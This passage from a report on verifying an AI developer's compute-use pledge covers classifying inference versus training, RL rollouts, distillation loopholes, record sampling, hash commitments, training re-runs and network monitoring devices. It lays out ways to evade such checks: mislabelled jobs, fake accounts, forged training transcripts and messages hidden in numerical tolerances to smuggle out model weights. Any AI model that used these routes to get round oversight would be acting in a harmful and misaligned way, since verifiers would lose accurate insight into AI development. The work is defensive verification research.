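Kimpson and colleagues' detector isn't designed for asynchronous training, in which the chips don't all wait for each other before continuing. In a separate simulation of an asynchronous run, the three decision rules they tried detected training in 47, 59 and 100 percent of recordings. The rule that detected it in every recording also classified all five harmless loads as training. If frontier developers moved most of their training to asynchronous methods, a meter on the building would be much less useful, though the backward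 pass and the weight updates would still affect readings at the chip.

None of the three studies mentions testing reinforcement-learning training. Chips generate rollouts by running inference, so a classifier using telemetry would probably label those chips as doing inference and detect training only during the weight updates. The label could then depend on which chips the attestor sampled and when.

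The attestor could still use this mixture to check the "rl-code" jobs in the invented log, each of which held 7,000 chips for a week. A genuine reinforcement-learning job should spend a good part of its chip time on rollouts. If all 7,000 chips showed an unbroken training rhythm all week, the work would look more like pretraining, and the attestor should ask to see the rollouts and their scores. The expected amount of inference would depend on the job, and without published measurements the attestor would have to learn it from the developer's other reinforcement-learning runs.

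## Handling inference that helps to build the next model

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that developers might one day be able to prove, including that certain chips are running only inference and no training. A developer could truthfully say this about chips that had spent six weeks generating training data for its next model, because the claim doesn't cover where the output went.

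Inference that helps to build the next model affects how much a pause in training achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if companies delay training runs while their software keeps improving, they build up a "software overhang", a stock of unused progress that could cause a sudden jump once training resumes. A stock of training data could have a similar effect. The 42-day pledge allows the developer to build up both, so an attestor could correctly certify compliance even if the pause had set the developer back very little.

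### Rollouts

After each update in reinforcement-learning training, the developer's software sends the new weights to the chips that produce rollouts. Those chips then run the updated model on the next batch of tasks, usually several times per task. A telemetry classifier would correctly label this work as inference.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a set-up in which some chips only generate rollouts and the rest only update the model. A developer could enter the two groups in the scheduler as separate jobs, and the rollout job would look much like a service for customers.

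Rollouts take most of the time in most published measurements. In *History Rhymes* (2025), they took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they used 70 percent of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements of between 70 and over 90 percent, but found only 49 and 58 percent in their own smaller tests. They attribute the lower figure to shorter answers.

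Each "rl-code" job in the invented log used about 1.2 million chip-hours. By these measurements, rollouts would account for between 0.6 and 1.1 million of those chip-hours, which is too wide a range to show much about any one job.

Producing the rollouts takes only about a quarter of the FLOP in reinforcement-learning training if the developer trains once on each, because training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference. It takes most of the time because the chips repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory, and chips that finish early often wait for the longest answer. A promise to limit reinforcement-learning training therefore needs to specify the unit and whether rollouts count.

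Some training consists mostly of running a model whose weights never change. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest useful concepts to a larger one, which then attempts the problem. Almost all the computing goes into running the larger model to find out whether the suggestions helped. An attestor who looked only for weight updates would miss most of the computing used in this kind of training.

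Rollouts leave traces that customer service usually doesn't. The records should contain several answers to the same task, the score of each answer, and often the probability the model gave to each token. The chips also need new weights regularly. *SortedRL* reports that one round of rollouts with a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. At 2 bytes per weight, each new version is about 64 gigabytes, so chips that receive that much every half hour are unlikely to be serving customers.

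The developer could send new weights less often. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, ECHO-2, that calculates how much rollout capacity a training job needs, partly from how out of date the weights may be. But training on answers from an outdated model can make the updates less reliable, which limits how long the developer can wait between sending new weights.

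### Synthetic data and distillation

A model can also write training data for a later model, such as worked solutions or rephrased documents. The chips run inference and store the output, and it might be months before anyone trains on it. The model's weights don't change while it writes the data, so the attestor won't see regular deliveries of new weights.

Distillation is a related method in which a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher", usually a larger model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) includes distillation and inference among the loopholes in laws that regulate models by their training compute.

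The invented pledge has this loophole too. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights writes 10 trillion tokens, and a new student with 100 billion weights trains on them. A common estimate is 2 FLOP per weight for each token of inference, and 6 for training:

teacher's inference = 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

student's training = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Only the student's training counts towards the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would keep its promise while spending 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on the new model. The teacher's share would take about 14 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, and probably more, because inference often uses chips less efficiently. An attestor could easily notice that much computing in the accounts, but would still have to find out what it was for.

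### Checkpoint tests and research agents

Developers run inference to test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and the test produces a set of scores. They use the scores to make decisions about the later model, such as whether to change the mix of training data or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Job 7215 in the invented log, which tested base-9, used less than one chip-hour, so chip-hours are a poor guide to how much such a test matters.

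Testing a checkpoint may also show that the model has become dangerous. If an attestor counted every checkpoint test against a limit on development, the developer would have a reason to test less. One of Casper and colleagues' aims is that accounting rules should not discourage responsible risk reduction. The rules could exempt small tests, provided the attestor can see the results and the total stays below an agreed limit.

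AI agents that do research for the developer are harder to handle. They run on inference, but they write code, plan experiments and analyse the results. Their work may improve how the next model is trained, even if none of their output appears in its training data. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the company's business plan.

AI agents that do research may need relatively few chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the development of AI, predicts that in 2027 the leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run such agents, 20 percent to generate synthetic data, and 35 percent for research experiments. If these forecasts are right, requiring at least 70 percent of compute to serve customers could leave plenty of room for the agents but restrict the experiments they need.

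### How much computing this could involve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, has estimated, mostly from press reports, how OpenAI and Anthropic divided their spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* does the same for the first half of 2026 using Anthropic's prospectus.

| Developer and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving customers | Share for serving |
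|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | About $2.7 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% |

The last row leaves out free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates at up to $640 million. If free users count as customers, the share for serving could reach 34 percent.

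Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a small share of research and development spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Shares of spending differ slightly from shares of computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

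None of these figures separates internal inference from training. Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared by all workloads. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.9 billion went to rollouts, synthetic data or research agents.

The hypothetical developer is an easy case because 70 percent of its chip-hours go to customers. If it divided its chip-hours the way Anthropic divides its spending, the attestor would have to classify about 67 million chip-hours of internal work.

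### Matching customer inference to bills

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 of those spend $10 million or more. An attestor could check the hours declared for external inference by asking a sample of the largest customers to confirm how many tokens they used.

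The attestor then has to convert tokens into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = tokens served ÷ tokens that one chip serves per hour

Suppose each of the invented developer's chips serves 2 million tokens an hour. The 71.0 million chip-hours declared for customers should then have produced 142 trillion tokens. If bills and usage records support only 120 trillion, they account for 60 million chip-hours. The remaining 11 million would be enough for a forbidden run or a great many rollouts.

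The result depends heavily on the conversion rate. If each chip served 1.7 million tokens an hour, the same 120 trillion tokens would account for nearly all the declared hours. The rate varies with the model, the length of the requests and the number of requests a chip handles at once. The attestor should measure it separately for each model, preferably by replaying a sample of real traffic on a few chips.

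Bills are weaker evidence for individual subscribers, who may pay a flat fee, and free users have no bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access could take up to 7 percent of Anthropic's compute. The same share of the hypothetical cluster would be about 7 million chip-hours. A developer could disguise rollouts as free traffic by creating fake accounts. The attestor would need to sample accounts and check that they behave like real users, which raises privacy questions that the attestor and developer should settle beforehand.

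Employees also use the products that their company sells, so the attestor should count tokens by account rather than by server. A serving chip might process a bank's question and, a second later, an engineer's request for help designing a training run. The second request is internal inference, even though it used the same model and chip.

### Three ways round a floor for customers

A customer's bill shows that someone outside the company paid for the output, but the output may still end up in the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project acknowledges three loopholes in its floor for customers.

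A developer could generate a large stock of synthetic data before a floor or a pause begins and train on it later. The group suggests no specific remedy.

An attestor could record which datasets exist when the period starts and check whether later training runs use them. But this would require access to runs after the period ends, and the developer might keep copies elsewhere. At about 4 bytes per token, the 10 trillion tokens in the distillation example would take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The attestor could more easily examine the scheduler logs from the months before the pledge and report any unusual amount of internal inference. That wouldn't prevent stockpiling, but it would show readers how much the developer had prepared for the pause.

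The developer could also get training data or graded rollouts from a customer that had produced them with the developer's model. This work would look like ordinary inference for a real, paying customer, so the group suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

The attestor can check part of this by comparing the developer's customers with its suppliers. A data company that bought 5 trillion tokens from the developer and sold it a dataset a month later would need a close look. The attestor should also look for data the developer received without paying, because a ban on buying wouldn't cover gifts, swaps or a shared research project. Deciding what counts as AI-generated is even harder, because a supplier may sell answers that people wrote with help from a model, and ordinary web pages contain machine-written text.

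Lifland describes a version of this loophole that involves no dataset. A developer's model could do AI research for an outside customer, who passes the results back, or the developer could use a competitor's model for its own research. In the second case, the computing would run on the competitor's chips, so the developer's cluster records would not show it. The attestor would have to look for it in invoices and staff accounts.

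The third loophole is training on customers' conversations, which the group would have companies promise not to do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest recording whether each piece of customer inference feeds into training and listing separately any that does, even when the company has paraphrased the conversation first. In their example of a developer's accounts, ordinary customer inference takes 19 percent of compute, and customer inference that feeds into development takes another 2 percent.

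To check the promise, the attestor can read the list of datasets for each training run and see which jobs accessed the stored conversations. The attestor could also open ordinary customer accounts, write distinctive invented facts into the conversations, and search the training data for them. Paraphrasing would probably defeat a search for exact wording, but an unusual fact might still be recognizable. Finding none of the facts would be only weak evidence that the developer kept the promise, because it might have used conversations from other accounts.

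A complete ban could also do harm. A developer may want to train its misuse detectors on examples of real misuse, which come from customer data. The rule could allow this for named detectors if the attestor can confirm that their training data goes nowhere else.

When customers don't let the developer keep their conversations, the developer can't train on those conversations, but the attestor must rely on token counts and bills because it has no text to read. A partner company that secretly generated data for the developer would have good reason to choose such an account.

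### Following internal output to its destination

For internal inference, the attestor needs to know who used the output and for what. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record the account, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation if the company keeps it, and whether the output feeds into training. Each entry would also link to any research jobs the model launched, and each job would link to the agent that started it.

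With these records, the attestor can start from a large inference job, look for its output in storage, and see which programs opened the file. The attestor can also start from a training run and check which job produced each of its datasets. The second approach is probably better for training data, because a run has a limited number of datasets and any without a known origin would stand out. Neither approach would detect a forbidden use that hasn't happened yet, such as training the next model on data the developer is saving for it.

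A model's ideas are harder to trace than the files it produces. If an agent writes code, the developer's code archive should show who approved it and which training runs used it. If the agent only gives a researcher good advice, the conversation may be the only record. The attestor could read a sample of conversations and interview the researchers, but would have to judge how much the model had helped, because chip-hours can't measure that.

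Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems and people together classify the workloads. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it says don't advance capabilities. It would choose these projects at random, with those that used more computing more likely to be chosen. If misclassified projects used 10 percent of the computing in this category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If they used 2 percent, the chance would be only about 45 percent. Both figures assume that the auditor would recognise a misclassified project from its description.

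Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all chip-hours, the error for the invented cluster would be about 6 million chip-hours, nearly enough for a forbidden run. That error might be tolerable for a claim about the customers' share, but not for the pledge.

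Two of the loopholes that worry them most are using compute outside the company and classifying capabilities work as something else. They point out that both can happen without deliberate deception, since teams under pressure may come to describe their work in whatever way the rules favour. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither, which would at least give the attestor two more claims to test.

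### Safety research and capabilities research

The attestor may also have to decide whether internal work makes models safer or more capable. Suppose researchers develop a way to catch a model cheating on programming tasks. This is safety research, but the company could also use the method to score rollouts more accurately, which would probably make the next model better at programming.

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The cheating detector would therefore count as capabilities research. The attestor wouldn't have to weigh the two benefits, but much useful safety work would count against the company's limit, so the company might do less of it. Dean and Larsen concede that a clear definition is difficult, but argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as work outside the capabilities category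 can't greatly improve capabilities.

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that requires publication, which avoids having to judge intent. An attestor could check compliance fairly easily for a finished project by comparing the logged jobs with the published code and results. The rule would work well for synthetic data and rollouts, because the company could publish the dataset and its competitors would benefit as much as the company did. It would work less well for research agents, whose conversations may contain details of the company's private code.

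The timing of publication could also be a problem. A company that publishes six months after finishing the work has had a six-month lead. At the end of a 42-day period, many projects would still be unfinished, and the attestor could certify only that the company had promised to publish them. The rule should therefore set a publication deadline and count chip-hours spent on work that misses it as capabilities research.

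Publication has a further drawback if the aim is to slow the whole field, because every other developer can use any capabilities work that is still done. A leading company would probably do less capabilities work under this rule, but one that is behind might be willing to publish if it expected this to attract staff or customers.

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that doesn't require publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute was used for safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its own models. The government would adjust the required share accordingly. This would keep sensitive work private, but the auditors would have to judge the value of research that may not yet have been applied to anything.

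The think tank IFP proposes a narrower approach, which is to identify the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources to serving customers, developing new applications or working on safety. If the list of risky activities was specific enough, an attestor would have fewer borderline projects to judge.

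For the 42-day pledge, the attestor can mostly ignore this question, because the pledge forbids certain runs whatever their purpose. The question becomes important if the developer also claims that it slowed down its research or used a certain share of its computing for safety. The table lists the evidence the attestor would need to classify the main kinds of inference.

| Workload | What the chips do | Purpose | Evidence that would settle it |
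|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers who pay by the token | Inference | External service | Bills, customers' own usage records and measured tokens per chip-hour |
| Serving subscribers and free users | Inference | External service | Token counts by account and a sample of accounts |
| Customer conversations used in training | Inference, then training on other chips or at another time | External service and model development | Access records for stored conversations and the dataset lists of training runs |
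| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Inference, with weight updates on the same or other chips | Model development | Repeated attempts at the same tasks, scores and regular deliveries of new weights |
| Synthetic data | Inference | Usually model development, possibly much later | Stored output, the programs that opened it and the dataset lists of later runs |
| Running a teacher for distillation | Inference | Training a student model | The student's training code and the origin of its data |
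| Testing checkpoints | Inference | Guiding a training run, checking safety or both | The tests, their results and the decisions that followed |
| AI agents doing research | Inference, sometimes launching experiments or training | Capabilities research, safety research or both | Conversations, launched jobs, approved code, interviews and any published results |
| Monitoring for misuse | Inference | Protecting a service | A link from each monitoring job to the traffic it checked |

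## Checking that the records are true

The developer writes the job labels, keeps the logs and lists the datasets, so an attestor who only compared these records with one another might certify a consistent but invented story. The records cover 93.8 million declared chip-hours, too many to examine one by one, so the attestor has to draw a random sample and examine it closely. This works only if the developer can't rewrite the records after learning which ones the attestor drew.

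### How many chip-hours to draw

Suppose a share f of the chip-hours has a false label, and the attestor checks n of them, drawn independently and at random. The chance of finding at least one false label is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chip-hours have false labels, a single draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and the developer escapes detection only if all n draws miss. The forbidden run would take about 6.9 percent of the cluster's chip-hours, so 42 draws would have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. If only 1 percent of the chip-hours had false labels, the attestor would need 299 draws for the same chance.

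Cankaya calculates that checking 3,000 sampled records and finding none false gives 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of all the records are false, however many there are. The share of records that must be checked therefore falls as clusters grow and produce more records.

The formula assumes that the attestor recognises every false label it draws. If the check catches only 80 percent of them, f falls to 0.8 × 6.9 percent, and the attestor needs 53 draws instead of 42. This also assumes that the failures are independent. If the developer has found a disguise that always passes the check, a thousand draws would do no better than one, so the attestor should use several kinds of check and keep some of them secret.

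Because of the safety margins used for the chip count, the attestor has to rule out a smaller share of false labels, about 1.7 percent. Ruling that out takes about 175 draws, or 220 with the 80 percent check.

The attestor has to sample chip-hours rather than jobs. Suppose the log lists 100,000 jobs, one of which is the forbidden run under a false name. A sample of 299 jobs, drawn with equal probability, would include that run only 0.3 percent of the time. A sample of 299 chip-hours would almost certainly include part of it. The attestor can number the chip-hours in log order and use random numbers to select them.

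Job 7021, which is recorded as serving customers on 40,000 chips, would come up in about 43 percent of the draws. Each draw picks one chip and one hour, and the attestor has to check what that chip was doing in that hour. Confirming that job 7021 served customers in general isn't enough, because the developer could have trained a model on 7,000 of the job's chips.

Neither side should choose the random numbers alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a coin-flip procedure that would work here, though it was designed for network equipment. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and a simple calculation combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's.

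Some draws will turn up honest mistakes. If clerks mislabelled 1 percent of the chip-hours, 42 draws would have a 34 percent chance of including at least one. Cankaya warns that a cheat can pass off a real violation as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on how to respond to a mismatch, such as by requiring an explanation within two days and a second sample from the same team's jobs.

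### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Once the attestor has drawn a chip-hour, it needs a way to connect the record to what the chip did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed doing this through the model's weights. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

In this framework, each chip's built-in software (its firmware) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware would also save a hash of the copy where the developer couldn't alter it. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

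The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order of use and the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. For each hash on a sampled chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the exact weights that were hashed. Weights are the product of a long series of updates, so it should be very hard to invent a different, believable run that ends in the same weights.

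Shavit's sample size follows from the same formula as before. A 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy 3.8 percent of 100,000 chips, if each did 10^15 operations a second. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one during the run. A randomly chosen chip would therefore hold evidence of the run with a probability of about 3.6 percent, and inspecting 63 randomly chosen chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of finding some. The guarantee covers only runs that go on to twice the threshold, because snapshots from before the threshold don't prove a violation.

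The framework would show which training run produced the weights on a chip, and so how large that run was. The inspector has to trust the chipmaker that signs the firmware and be able to recognise a chip that someone has opened. Chips would pause briefly for each snapshot, but storage may be the larger burden. At the 14 bytes per weight used earlier, a week of hourly saves for a model with 123 billion weights takes up about 290 terabytes. The developer would have to keep transcripts of small experiments too, because a snapshot alone doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one.

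Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems. For example, firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The hypothetical developer can't wait until new firmware is available, but it could start keeping transcripts immediately.

### Re-running part of a job

With a transcript, the attestor can test a training job without repeating all of it. In proof of learning, a method Shavit builds on, the verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions of the model. Trusted chips start from the earlier version, repeat the recorded updates on the recorded data, and compare the result with the later version. A close match is evidence that the recorded training led from one to the other.

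About 43 of the 175 draws would select training or experiments. If each of these meant repeating one hour of work on 7,000 chips, the re-runs would take about 300,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of what the cluster supplied in 42 days. The actual total would probably be lower, because many experiments use far fewer chips and the developer could save its models more often. The other 132 draws would select customer service, where the attestor could replay a few requests using almost no compute.

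The developer could try to forge a transcript that passes the test but describes training that never took place. Researchers have already forged transcripts that pass the original version of proof of learning. A dishonest AI developer would also be harder to stop than the cheats that method was designed to stop, because the developer knows how the real run went and might use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself.

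Shavit suggests requiring developers to submit hashes of their settings and training data before a run begins, when nobody knows which weights will result. Another rule would require every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. This would prevent a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, which is also a concern under the 42-day pledge. But the pledge lets developers fine-tune existing models, so each job under it would have to start from either reproducible random weights or a model already on the attestor's list. Committing to the data in advance also works badly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its rollouts during training.

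A successful re-run doesn't rule out inflated hours in the log, so the attestor should also time the re-run. If a segment takes 20 minutes on the same kind and number of chips, but the log records an hour, two thirds of the logged chip-hours are unexplained.

The attestor will rarely own thousands of AI chips, but Cankaya describes a way to use untrusted ones. A small, simple computer under the verifier's control sends the chips the inputs and compares their output with the recorded answer. It never sends them that answer, so they can't simply return a copy of it. The attestor could borrow part of the developer's own cluster for this, after disconnecting it from the rest of the network so that the developer, who knows the answer, can't send it to the chips.

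### Why two honest runs can differ

Running the same job twice often gives slightly different numbers. Chips round the result of every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. With four-digit arithmetic, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A model's output depends on a vast number of such additions.

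The order can change with the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together), which varies from moment to moment with customer demand. *DiFR* (2025) says that an exact comparison is possible when the verifier can hold the model, software and hardware fixed, but that statistical checks will probably still be needed where services use a mixture of them. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a product for verifiable inference that avoids the mixture by allowing only one chip architecture in each deployment.

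More recent work suggests that exact matches are easier to get than they seemed. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary, unmodified software. When the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same, repeated runs agreed in every bit, even on different chips of the same model. The results depended on the batch size but not on the content of the other requests in the batch. The only unpredictable results came from some models in compressed integer formats, whose software let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

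Most of the necessary information stays the same throughout a job, so the developer would mainly have to record the batch size, one extra whole number each time the model runs. Other approaches fix the order of the additions. According to Cankaya, an early version of this reduced a service's speed by about 20 percent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own version.

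The verifier may not need the same kind of chip as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of a small language model's calculations on several kinds of Nvidia chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also addresses how an auditor could repeat an AI chip's work on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed, so replaying the work on the original kind of chip is more practical for now.

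These experiments covered inference only. Shavit expected two repetitions of the same training to diverge gradually, so an attestor who repeats an hour of training should plan to accept a near match. To set the tolerance, the attestor could repeat that hour twice and measure how much the results differ. A small tolerance matters little for the pledge, because a false account of what 7,000 chips did for an hour should produce a mismatch much larger than rounding error.

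Tolerance matters more if the developer might hide messages in the small differences it allows. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the customer output of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could secretly carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a serious concern between rival states, but the invented developer is allowed to copy its own models out of the building, so it has no need to hide them in customer output.

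### Fixing the records as they are made

Sampling gives the developer a reason to alter its records before handing them over. Hash commitments prevent this with very little work. Every hour, the developer would calculate a hash of the past hour's scheduler log, utilization records, storage logs and batch sizes, and send only the hash to the attestor. When the attestor later asks for the records of a certain hour, it recalculates the hash and compares it with the one it originally received.

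Each hourly hash should also cover the previous one, so that nobody can remove an hour from the middle of the series. The developer should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, where each pair is hashed together to make the one above, it can later reveal one entry out of a million and prove that the entry belongs by showing about 20 other hashes.

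The commitments prove that the records existed in that form when the attestor received the hash, but not that they were true. A developer could commit to false records from the first hour, but it would have to invent them before knowing which ones the attestor would draw, and keep them consistent with customers' bills, power readings and the weights it saves. The interval between hashes matters because a developer that sent only one, at the end of the 42 days, would have had six weeks to make false records consistent.

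The attestor has to trust only the hash function and its own copy of the hashes. A standard hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for the whole period would take up about 32 kilobytes. The underlying records take up more space, but the developer has to keep most of them anyway. Any developer could start this within days.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

The developer still chooses what goes into its logs. Cankaya and colleagues want to take this choice away by placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would work roughly as follows:

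1. It overwrites the parts of each network packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers from the coin-flip procedure.
2. It holds packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends them to the verifier. The developer stores the contents.
4. A glass splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the developer an identical copy of what leaves, so it can check that the verifier receives only hashes.
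5. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared work explains it.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, but both have to trust that the device sits on the only route in or out. This requires guards and inspections to rule out hidden cables and radio links. The design would establish what data crossed the boundary and make the results of a forbidden run hard to take out, but it wouldn't directly stop the run. It is therefore a poor fit for the 42-day pledge, which forbids the run itself.

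Building a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers an estimated few months, and the parts would cost less than the labour. Nobody has validated the complete design in hardware. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. However, other engineers have built equipment that does part of the job at full speed.

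Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a complete verification system built around such devices. The developer lists what each stretch of traffic was, and the verifier picks random stretches to check. The data from those stretches goes to at least three small, isolated computer clusters inside the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party a third. Each cluster repeats the declared work and tests whether it follows the rules, for example by checking whether it was training or inference. A verdict leaves the room holding the clusters only if they all agree.

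If the developer can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the repeated work gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so an investigation follows. The draft also includes an optional memory test, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and requests pieces of it under a time limit to show that nothing else is stored there. At the end of the 42 days, such a test could wipe out a hidden model left on the serving chips. The test would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its built-in drives.

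Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but this is a target, not a measured cost. The traffic of real AI data centres is still an open question, and the packet-cleaning device doesn't yet exist in the simple, fixed form the draft calls for. The draft, the network device and the exact-replay experiments also share a lead author, so they are less independent than three separate publications might suggest.

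These systems suit inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips running inference sends out little more than text, which is easy to record. In a training cluster, thousands of chips constantly exchange far larger amounts of data, so the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster.

### Slow connections between groups of chips

The difference in traffic makes Scher and Thiergart's slow connections suitable for the serving chips. Before the pledge begins, the developer could divide these chips into groups of 128 and limit the connection between each group and everything else. The attestor would check the cables and network equipment at the start, visit at random afterwards and read the traffic counters.

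Over 42 days, a group of 128 chips could do about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the forbidden run, so dozens of groups would have to share the work. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and each group has to send 2 bytes per weight after every update:

data per exchange = 10^11 weights × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

time per exchange at 1 gigabit a second = 1,600 seconds

exchanges possible in 42 days = about 2,300

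If each update used 10^19 FLOP, the run would need a million updates and would take far longer than 42 days. But with a training method in which the groups exchange results only every 500 updates, the run would need only 2,000 exchanges and would just fit within the 42 days. The limit therefore needs a wide safety margin.

The same connection has to carry customers' answers, so it can't be too slow. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging. At the earlier rate of 2 million tokens per chip per hour, a group of 128 chips would send roughly 0.11 gigabits a second. A limit of 0.2 gigabits a second would leave room for this traffic and allow only about 450 exchanges in 42 days. A developer might still evade the limit by compressing its exchanges heavily.

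A well-enforced limit would show that the serving chips took no part in a large shared training run, however they were labeled. It would provide no evidence about the 22.8 million chip-hours of training and experiments, which need fast connections. The attestor has to trust that there are no hidden cables and that nobody carries drives between groups. The equipment is ordinary, so the main drawback is lost flexibility. The developer couldn't switch serving chips to research when demand is low at night, and it might have to rearrange its network before the pledge starts. It would also need another arrangement for any model too large to run on 128 chips.

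### Messages signed by the chips

In hardware attestation, a chip signs messages with a secret key that the manufacturer has put into it. When the chip starts, its firmware hashes the software about to run. The attestor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The attestor can then use a matching public key from the manufacturer to check that the response came from a genuine chip and was not copied from an earlier exchange.

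Such messages could help confirm serial numbers and detect altered firmware, but they are weaker evidence about the kind of work being done. The same program can fine-tune a model for an hour or pretrain one for six weeks, and the two jobs differ in their data and duration. To distinguish them, the chips would have to sign a running record of what they computed, as in Shavit's framework or the tamper-proof enclosures of Petrie and colleagues. Both approaches need more development.

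Shavit treats it as generally accepted that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, and so relies on inspectors to find the damage. Cankaya goes further and advises the field against trying to build complex chips that two rival states could both trust, because researchers have hidden sabotage in chips so well that even an electron microscope could hardly reveal it. For the invented pledge, most readers would probably accept an independent chipmaker's word, but they should be more careful if the developer designed the chips itself or the chipmaker owns part of the developer.

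Where the feature already exists, using it should cost little, but many older chips lack it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could prove that a certain answer came from a certain model without showing anyone the weights, but the proof would take an enormous amount of computing. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself would take well under a second, so the proof multiplies the work by more than a thousand. For inference, the developer can keep this manageable by proving only a sample of answers. Cankaya estimates that ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out with 95 percent confidence that more than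 0.28 percent of the records are false. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take ten times as many chips, if the computing needed for a proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far. If training had a similar overhead, proving one hour of work on 7,000 chips would take at least 7 million chip-hours, about as much as the forbidden run.

### What an attestor could use now

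For an engagement starting today, hourly hash commitments are the first measure to put in place. They require almost no resources, and without them the developer could adjust its records to fit the sample. They need to start immediately because a hash sent in the fifth week can't reveal changes already made to the first week's records.

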